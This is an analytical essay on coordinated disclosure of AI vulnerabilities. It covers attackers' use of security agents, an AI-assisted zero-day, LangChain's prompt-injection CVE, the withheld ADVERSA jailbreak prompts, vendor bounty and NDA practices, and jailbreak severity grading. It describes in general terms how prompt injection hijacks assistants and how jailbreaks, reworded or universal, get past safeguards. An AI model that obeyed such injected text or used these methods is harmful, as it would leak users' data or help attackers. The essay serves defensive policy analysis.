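There is now direct evidence that attackers use AI tools built for security testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to China who used two publicly available agents, HexStrike AI and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker ran HexStrike AI with a memory system that recorded what the agent had found out about the target, so the agent could choose its next reconnaissance tool by itself. The attacker used Strix to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Both uses would have been legitimate if the targets' owners had agreed to them.

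This case shows that attackers also use published tools, but not that publishing the tools did more harm than good. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not report whether the agents got the attacker into either organisation. Someone capable of running several agents with a shared memory might also have managed with private software, or with a general-purpose model and ordinary scanners. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession is fairly likely for a state-backed group, and much less likely for an amateur who downloads the same program.

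Evidence of how release helps defenders is missing as well. When a company uses Strix to find and fix a flaw in its own website, any break-in this prevents won't appear in threat reports. A collection of misuse cases will therefore make release look bad even if it prevents more attacks than it causes. Such a collection can also understate the harm, because investigators see only some intrusions and can't always tell which software an attacker used. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, although individual incidents confirm that attackers use them.

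Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse public CVE records and check demonstration exploits. Google believes this gives the group a larger stock of working exploits than it could practically assemble without AI. This suggests that a packaged collection of known attacks adds little for such a group, which can make its own. But a collection would still save less organised attackers that work.

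Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code that contains knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases. WooYun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws, collected the cases between 2010 and 2016. Few of those flaws can still be open, but an AI model that has them as examples may notice similar mistakes in new code that it would otherwise miss. Google reports the experiments but doesn't say whether they led to any successful attack. If the method works, even a collection of only old, public attacks can help someone find new ones, a possibility that the small model leaves out.

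The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google attributes to criminals working with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source program for administering computer systems through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but the criminals still needed valid passwords. The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring the second check. Conventional tools that look for crashes tend to miss such errors, while language models are getting better at spotting them.

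Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained long, textbook-style explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google is highly confident that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, and doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it can't show how much of the work the criminals did themselves.

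The planned attack may never have happened. Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented it, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals had also made errors that probably hindered them. Google reported the flaw to the vendor, which issued a patch. By Google's account, the criminals found the flaw with a model's help and did not take it from a security tool, so the known-attacks-only rule would not have kept it from them. The private report helped defenders because the criminals already had the exploit and the vendor didn't yet know about the flaw.

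## Can an attack on an AI model be a zero-day in the way a software bug can?

When Google found the criminals' zero-day, it had one vendor to tell, and that vendor could issue a patch. The strict definition of a zero-day assumes that someone can fix the flaw and that they learn of it at a particular moment. Neither is certain with a language model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of how people should disclose an "AI 0-day". Two of its questions are still open: what counts as patching an AI system, and whether people should presume that such systems are vulnerable, which would make private warnings about new attacks unnecessary.

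### Five differences from a memory bug

A memory bug is a typical case for the ordinary disclosure rules. For example, a program might reserve space for a file name of 100 characters but never check the name's length. A longer name overwrites the memory next to that space, and a skilled attacker may be able to use this to take control of the program.

| Question | Memory bug | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
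|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one vendor to warn? | Usually | One for each model it works on | Often two, the maker of the model and the maker of the product |
| Does a discrete fix exist? | Usually, a small change to the code | Rarely | Rarely in the model, sometimes in the product |
| Does the attack work elsewhere? | Only where the same code is in use | Sometimes, on unrelated models | Sometimes, on other products and models |
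| Does it work every time? | Often, once the exploit is well made | Often not | Often not |
| Does the fix cover the next version of the attack? | Yes, if it removes the mistake | Often not | Only if it limits what the product can do |

Software doesn't always have a single vendor either. Many products include libssh2, the connection component in Exploitarium's most serious entry, but its maintainers can write one repair that all of those products can adopt. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, there is no shared code to repair, and each company has to find its own defence. The researcher may also have to contact all three, since *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. For prompt injection, two companies can be responsible for defending even a single product. The company that trained the model behind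 Letterbox, the imaginary email assistant, can try to make the model ignore hostile instructions, and Letterbox's maker can stop the assistant from putting links in summaries.

The programmer fixes the memory bug by adding the missing check. Fixing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). Some attacks have no known remedy. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying images altered to fool classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues report little progress in making classifiers resist them. They add that ordinary computing has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general fix, and the internet still depends on BGP, an insecure routing protocol that is too entrenched to replace. In such cases engineers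 block the specific exploits they can, make attacks harder and add other layers of defence.

How long a vendor has known about an attack matters less if there is no fix. Vendors have known about prompt injection for years, so the class as a whole isn't a zero-day, but that doesn't protect a customer whose assistant follows a hidden instruction.

An attack that works on several unrelated models also complicates coordinated disclosure. A researcher might warn one company, wait for its fix and then publish, which would give attackers a working exploit against a second company that nobody had warned. The researcher can only find out which other models a jailbreak affects by trying it on them, whereas with a memory bug they can at least ask who uses the faulty code.

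An attack on a chatbot can be hard to repeat because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and then fail. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A vendor that tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no success, and may well close the report. An attacker who tries it 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. Vendors also update models without telling users, and Cattell and colleagues note that outsiders can't reproduce a problem after it has been repaired. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the details to an open text box.

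Finally, a vendor that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may leave others working. Software patches sometimes fail in the same way, as Heldt and colleagues saw when their agents blocked one exploit but not others. But a programmer can find the mistake in the code and check that it is gone, while a model's developer mostly has to judge from the model's behaviour whether a repair has worked. Even a successful repair may not last, because the problem can return when the developer trains the next version.

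### A prompt injection with a patch

Some attacks on AI products resemble attacks on ordinary software bugs. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had a component that answered mathematical questions by having the model write a short program, which LangChain then ran. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a different program, and LangChain would run it. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2023-29374, one of only two CVE records for machine-learning systems that Cattell and colleagues list. LangChain's developers replaced the step that ran programs with a library meant only to evaluate mathematical expressions.

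The LangChain case was probably so easy to handle because there was one project to warn, it could release a corrected version, and the repair didn't depend on recognising hostile wording. The developers repaired the software that acted on the model's answer. The model was as easy to mislead as before, but LangChain would no longer run a harmful program that an attacker had persuaded the model to write.

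The other record concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), it was the only known entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022. An attacker could build a copy of the filter and use it to find ways past the real one. Here too the repair was outside the model, since the mitigation was to limit the information outsiders could get from the system. But the catalogue was inconsistent. When researchers found a way around a malware detector from Cylance, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw got no CVE record.

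Whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability can depend on the product. Cattell and colleagues argue that a basic chatbot may not be meaningfully vulnerable, while an assistant with access to someone's email or calendar needs protection. The same hidden sentence might make the chatbot give a silly answer and the assistant leak private messages, so a toolmaker can't tell from the attack text alone which will happen.

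### Known class, new input

Many attacks on language models have no simple fix like LangChain's. For these attacks, how a toolmaker interprets the known-attacks-only rule matters a lot. If a scanner rewords a published jailbreak until one version gets past the model's safeguards, the method is known but the wording that worked is undisclosed.

In ordinary software, an unreported flaw is a zero-day even if its type is familiar, as with the web shop's missing check. Security has one catalogue for types of weakness, CWE, and another for individual vulnerabilities, CVE. Sinha and colleagues model their division of AI flaws on this pair. By this standard, a new jailbreak that works on a current model is an undisclosed vulnerability, even if it uses an old technique.

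The comparison somewhat undersells the scanner, though. The shop software's vendor can fix the flaw by adding the missing check, so a report of the flaw is what it needs. A model's vendor can't do much with a single attack sentence except block it or add it to the training data. It would learn more from data on how often its defences fail and against which attacks.

Cattell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some junk, so a report of one missed email has little use. Even thousands of missed emails may only lead the vendor to update the training data. But a report of an easy method for getting past the filter is valuable, because the vendor may have to change how the filter works.

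A toolmaker could use the same distinction. An input that got through once is an example of a weakness the vendor already knows about. But if a procedure gets through most of the time on a model whose vendor believes it has blocked that kind of attack, the vendor doesn't know that its defence fails. Toolmakers should treat such a procedure like a zero-day even if the class of attack is public. The line between the two is vague, and a tool can cross it after release. RedCodeAgent, for instance, stores and reuses its successful attacks, so a collection of lucky examples could gradually become a reliable method.

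### ADVERSA's withheld prompts

In *ADVERSA*, the independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had to decide what to do with new inputs that belonged to a known class of attack. Owiredu-Ashley trained a language model to attack other models and tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model faced the same five harmful objectives in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

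Owiredu-Ashley published the results but withheld the prompts, reasoning that the exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Owiredu-Ashley also withheld two of the five objectives, but researchers can request the withheld material. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not notified before publication "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified", only approaches already in the literature. Dingeto and Leeney gave a similar reason for not notifying vendors about AgentRedBench.

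This decision is defensible. AI companies already know that people jailbreak their models, and they train against it. They would learn little from four more examples, especially since Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each pairing of objective and model, so nobody can tell from the study whether any of the prompts would work twice. If everyone who ran an automated scanner reported every success, the companies would have to sort through thousands of reports about the same weakness.

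Disclosure norms are less settled for machine learning than for ordinary software. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes telling the vendor first as the consensus in security. It predicts a conflict of norms if someone publishes a newly found vulnerability in a learning algorithm overnight and a widely used product gets a CVE identifier as a result.

The first objection to the decision is that it is inconsistent. Owiredu-Ashley kept the prompts secret because the exact words could help an attacker, but told no vendor because the general approach was old. If the exact words would help an attacker, they would also help a vendor test its next model. As things stand, a researcher who asks may receive prompts that the three companies were never sent.

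The results also differed between companies. One objective succeeded against Claude and Gemini through the same general approach but failed against GPT-5.2. It was tried in only one conversation per model, so the difference could easily be luck. It could also mean that OpenAI had a defence the other two lacked, which Anthropic and Google could have checked by repeating the test. Sending each affected company the prompts that worked against its model would have taken three emails.

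Withholding the prompts gives limited protection, because Owiredu-Ashley released the attacking model with the rest of the software. Anyone with the hardware can use it to write new prompts. The experiment used four data-centre processors, which would be hard for an amateur to obtain but not for a well-funded group. ADVERSA uses only familiar approaches and omits the prompts known to have worked, but it can still produce an unlimited number of undisclosed ones.

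On balance, Owiredu-Ashley had good reasons for not publishing the prompts but weak reasons for not sending them to the vendors. If a class of attack is already documented, a researcher can fairly publish the general finding without waiting 90 days for a fix that may never come, but the vendor can still use the examples.

### Disclosure for flaws that aren't bugs

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process for cases like this, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They quote the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component and so excludes a hiring model that discriminates against a group of applicants. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which can cover bias and systematic errors as well as successful attacks.

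Developers would state the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and what its limits are. A report would then go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits one or more inputs, along with outputs that the model should not have produced, and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The vendor checks whether the examples support the report.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
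4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the vendor.
5. Once a report is accepted, the system keeps the examples and periodically tests the model with them again, in case the flaw returns.

This process deals well with attacks that work only some of the time. If Owiredu-Ashley had submitted a single successful prompt, the vendor could have answered that one success isn't enough evidence. The repeated tests also help with fixes that don't last. The process does less about attacks that affect several companies, since each report covers one model and its card.

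Its main weakness is that vendors write the cards. The scope section is supposed to exclude known problems that the vendor doesn't intend to fix, or can't fix, within the next year. One of Cattell and colleagues' sample statements describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. That is honest for a raw model that other companies will build on, but a vendor could use the same statement to avoid responsibility for a finished product. To limit this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, whatever the card originally said.

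Because flaws are judged against model cards, the same jailbreak could be a reportable flaw in a model whose card includes a promise of safe answers, but not in a model whose card has no promises. Whether a scanner reveals an undisclosed flaw would then depend on which model its user tests.

The proposal also needs more testing. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page from the AI-testing community AI Village, Cattell writes that the paper says little about drawbacks mostly because the process is untested. Cattell adds that a public red-teaming event was trying parts of it. Ordinary coordinated disclosure has worked for at least one model flaw. In 2023 Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days.

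### CERT/CC's experience with AI cases

CERT/CC has been adapting its existing process to AI cases. Householder and colleagues wrote up the lessons in 2024, and Longpre and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the established coordination centres have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes the practical difficulties, many of which the centre first encountered with internet-connected devices.

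People in AI don't agree on what disclosure policy to expect, or on what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. New vendors are also often unprepared for vulnerability reports. CERT/CC repeats decades-old arguments with vendors, who seem to move from denial to acceptance. A vendor may also have built somebody else's model into its product without being able to inspect it, and updating the model is difficult if the product depends on one version.

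CERT/CC also warns that most scanners cover AI systems poorly because they look for known vulnerabilities and rely on databases that developed around traditional computing.

Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, argue against separate disclosure centres for AI. Attackers go after the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or ordinary code. The LangChain case supports this view, since a specialist in AI flaws might have concentrated on the model and missed the easier repair in the software. The combined approach is also further along in practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that CERT/CC can assign CVE identifiers to AI flaws it receives through FLARE-AI, a new reporting system, and can check whether other vendors' products share them. But discrimination by a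 hiring model still fits poorly into a security process, and Cattell and colleagues' wider definition is more useful for such cases.

For flaws that nobody can patch, Sinha and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to wait longer before publishing and to involve more parties. Involving more parties makes sense if a model is part of many products, but the longer wait is harder to justify. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expected fixes for machine-learning flaws to be slower and less complete than software patches, and users to carry more of the responsibility for protecting themselves. Users can't do that if they don't know about the flaw. A long embargo is reasonable while a vendor is working on a defence, but if no defence is coming, it mainly delays a company from learning that it should remove its assistant's access to email.

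## Where can a new attack on an AI system be reported?

A toolmaker who follows the known-attacks-only rule will leave a new attack out of the tool, but the rule doesn't cover where to report it. For ordinary software, the toolmaker can write to the vendor's security contact, and to CERT/CC if nobody answers. It is harder to find anyone who will accept a report of a jailbreak. This may partly explain why, in Happe and Cito's audit, none of the papers that describe bypassing a model's safeguards mentions telling the model's provider. The toolmaker could also sell the attack to 0DIN, but 0DIN would then decide when to publish it.

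### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, taken from lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site. Of these companies, 40% had a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and others accepted reports without paying. The researchers found no public channel for 96 companies (36%), not even an email address.

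Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and what they accepted varied a lot by type.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

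Companies accept reports more readily when the damage is of a kind also seen in ordinary software. A reporter who has made an email assistant leak a message is therefore more likely to succeed by describing the leak first and the prompt injection second. Someone reporting a jailbreak often can't show such damage. When companies explained why they excluded AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the flaws were hard to reproduce.

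Piao and colleagues class 46 companies as proactive, 115 as silent on AI flaws and 103 as restrictive. Of the restrictive companies, 96 have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. Companies in the silent group may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has repaired a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

A product's maker may also be the wrong recipient if the flaw is in a model licensed from another company, and the reporter may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that product makers in this position either forward reports or reveal which AI services they use.

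### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

The study covers policies up to August 2025, and the largest developers have changed theirs since. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's AI agent, for instance to make it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions, but not jailbreaks.

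Requiring an attack to work at least half the time makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some attacks that would be useful to criminals. If a hidden instruction works one time in five, someone who emails it to 1,000 users can expect to hijack about 200 assistants.

OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside these categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it can't reward "requests for general product improvements". Such rules would probably cover a flaw like LangChain's, which the developers repaired by replacing one component, but not a jailbreak that OpenAI could counter only by retraining the model.

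OpenAI wants jailbreaks that yield dangerous biological information, but it collects them privately. In its 2025 campaign, OpenAI (2025) took applications for only three weeks. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to make the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering its moderation. Such a prompt is called a universal jailbreak because it works across many different requests. Since July 2026 the programme has accepted applications at any time, and OpenAI (2026) has doubled the reward to $50,000. By comparison, OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary security, as Pogorelec reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

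Anthropic's main bug bounty covers code and infrastructure but not jailbreaks. Anthropic lists an email address for reporting jailbreaks in the bounty's policy and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

Anthropic has a confidential programme for biological threats. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants receive a list of harmful questions and free access to a model protected by the company's current classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers it produces are. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one already fixed.

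In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyberattacks |
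|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit? | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| May the finder publish? | The NDA covers all findings | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| May the finder tell other vendors? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google's bounty for AI products drew more than 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led a product team to act. It excluded jailbreaks from the start. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons:

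- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be impossible.

The point about sessions is weak for the worst jailbreaks, because if a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims are people outside the session. Duplicates are a problem, but OpenAI's programme avoids much of it by paying the first person whose prompt gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the last reason, pointing out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google can also learn from attacks it can't fully prevent, and it seems to agree, since it said in the same post that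 it planned grants for researchers to study jailbreaks.

According to Longpre and colleagues, by 2026 Google accepted reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes and directed reports about forbidden content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those channels, a feedback button and a form for legal complaints. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak works, and Google didn't promise to act on reports sent through either.

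Google is more liberal about publication. It requires reasonable notice before it will pay for a report, but it says "we buy bugs, not silence" and doesn't try to control what researchers disclose afterwards.

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. SpaceXAI refers people who want to report one to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

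### Secrecy without an end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both test models. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for OpenAI and others. They object to the missing reporting channels. They also object that reporters must stay silent with no end date under the existing programmes, and that companies grade the severity of reports themselves.

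They slightly overstate the lack of channels. They write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic's email address is open to everyone. It isn't clear, though, whether Anthropic extends to these reports any of the promises it makes for ordinary flaws, such as an acknowledgement within three business days.

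Their objection to the NDAs is more serious. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, a researcher who has signed one company's NDA may not be free to warn the others. The researcher also can't tell a government or the public how long the fix took.

These agreements also affect tools that leave out undisclosed attacks. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, an attack eventually becomes public, and these tools can then include it. An attack under a permanent NDA may never become public, so a company that uses a different model can't test for it with these tools.

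Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Malicious people could do harm with a jailbreak that still works. If participants published the test questions, others could tune their prompts to them. Details of the classifiers would help attackers get past them. Even after a company blocks a jailbreak, a reworded version may work. Anthropic's main bounty policy asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to avoid harm to its services, customers and others.

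Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. Under their proposal, an NDA would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, the researcher could describe the work in general terms and tell governments and other affected developers. They disagree with the companies mainly about how long researchers must stay silent and whom they may tell.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other. When Anthropic finds flaws in other companies' software, it aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch.

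Anthropic also treats cyberattacks and biology differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because the open cyber programme followed a dispute with the US government. Another possible reason is that biological information stays dangerous for longer. A vendor can patch the software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but it hardly justifies stopping a researcher from mentioning that a jailbreak existed and took two months to fix.

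Two British agencies have suggested a compromise. *From bugs to bypasses*, a post by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers how far disclosure methods from ordinary security can help with AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the post draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. The post suggests a hybrid model that would let any user take part and give trusted testers extra access. Parsons (2026) quotes it approvingly in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, but works for Intigriti, which sells bug bounty services, and so has a commercial reason to favour it. Still, the model would suit biology well, because anyone could report a jailbreak while only vetted testers would see the dangerous questions.

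The agencies also warn that opening a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they want a developer to have good basic security and to deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before it invites reports. They expect sorting the reports to take a lot of work, and recommend a clear scope and a unique identifier for each report. They leave some questions open, including how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

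### A two-stage repair

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first stage consists of changes companies could make now. They would narrow their NDAs, keep programmes open all year for a wide range of harms, and regularly share data on jailbreaks and defences. They would also publish their standards for judging severity and preferably allow appeals to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off the decision, which would appear in the published statistics.

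In the second stage, an independent clearing house would take over much of the work:

1. It would check the identity of the people who submit jailbreaks and hold them to narrower confidentiality terms.
2. Its staff and outside specialists would grade each jailbreak by a common standard.
3. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date.
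4. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how long repairs took.

The clearing house would do roughly what CERT/CC does for ordinary software, with payment added. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, so a single theft could harm them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose hosting the shared data securely, which would reduce that risk but not remove it. Small developers might also be unable to contribute much to the reward fund.

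A clearing house also can't make a company fix anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies leave reports unanswered because a written record could help people sue them later. They cite legal scholars who raised this worry in 2024, and note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This is evidence that AI companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that this is why reports go unanswered, since an overworked safety team could also fail to reply.

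### How bad is a jailbreak?

An incident in June 2026 illustrated the complaint about self-grading. Researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone for almost three weeks.

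Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak minor. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in late June that its severity was still in dispute. Without a common measure of severity, a company and a government could reach very different conclusions about the same finding.

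With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
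- On how many different tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an actual attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The sum gives a provisional level. Graders can raise it, for example if no quick remedy exists, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the grading stops at CJS-0.

The draft uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's score depends on timing. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. The same jailbreak used to find Log4Shell today would score CJS-0, because any scanner can detect it.

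The severity score depends partly on how easily others can get hold of the jailbreak. A technique that is already public gets the full score on this question, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A toolmaker who adds an undisclosed jailbreak to a popular scanner could therefore raise the jailbreak's severity, even though the model and the prompt stay the same. For the same reason, a known attack can be more serious than a secret one, especially while no fix exists.

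Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale and want other developers to take part. The scale limits a company's freedom to play down a finding, because graders can't reduce the total at the end. But graders still have to judge each of the four scores, and as long as they work for the company whose model failed, they still have an incentive to play the finding down. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't help with grading in the biological programmes.

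### Legal protection for testers

A researcher may not want to report a jailbreak if finding it broke the company's rules. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get harmful answers, and some also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith.

Anthropic's main bounty policy contains a safe harbour clause. Testers must avoid harming its systems, go no further than they need to prove the flaw, leave other people's accounts alone and obey the law. Anthropic decides whether they acted in good faith. Jailbreaks are out of scope for that bounty, so a researcher can't be sure that the clause covers work on them. Among the policies Piao and colleagues collected, 67% of those that mention AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others.

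In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarised a proposal by 34 researchers and practitioners for dealing with this and other obstacles. The group wants developers to promise not to sue unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules of engagement. This is better than leaving the decision to the company alone, because a researcher can read the rules beforehand. However, each promise would protect a researcher only from the company that made it, so someone testing an assistant built from three companies' products might need three promises.

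The group also proposed a standard report that would identify the system and the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and name the policy the output violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the reporter should also say how often the bad output appears, which would help with jailbreaks that work only occasionally. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass reports to everyone who could help fix the flaw, set a publication date in sensitive cases, and handle requests for more time.

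### One report for several companies

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that can pass flaws to CERT/CC, implements part of that plan. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included that question.

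A FLARE-AI report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In that last case the form refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because even keeping the evidence can be illegal.
2. The form asks for details that fit the answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
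3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
4. It suggests recipients based on the affected model, and the reporter chooses among developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases.
5. It sends the report to all of them. The reporter can also download the report and send it personally.

By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws. But the recipients keep copies, so someone reporting a dangerous attack would do better to send the report only to the affected developers and one coordinator.

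Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI with real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Getting an answer is also harder than delivering a report, and each recipient still decides what to do with the report.

FLARE-AI may be most useful for the findings that a scanner like garak produces in bulk, such as a reworded jailbreak that gets abusive text out of four models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid jailbreak programmes cover only universal jailbreaks about biology. With FLARE-AI, a toolmaker can combine the scanner's results into one report on the method, say how often it works on each model, and send it to all four developers at once.

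## Does the promise hold when the tool can find new vulnerabilities itself?

A scanner that rewords an old jailbreak mostly adds examples of a weakness vendors already know about, but an AI agent that tests ordinary software can find a flaw that nobody has reported. The agent's maker may have shipped no attacks, only a short program that gives a language model some tools and a task. Because the known-attacks-only rule covers only what is in the download, the maker can keep the promise while users end up with working zero-days.

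In 2024 this was mostly a theoretical worry, because agents were bad at finding flaws.

### When agents needed a description

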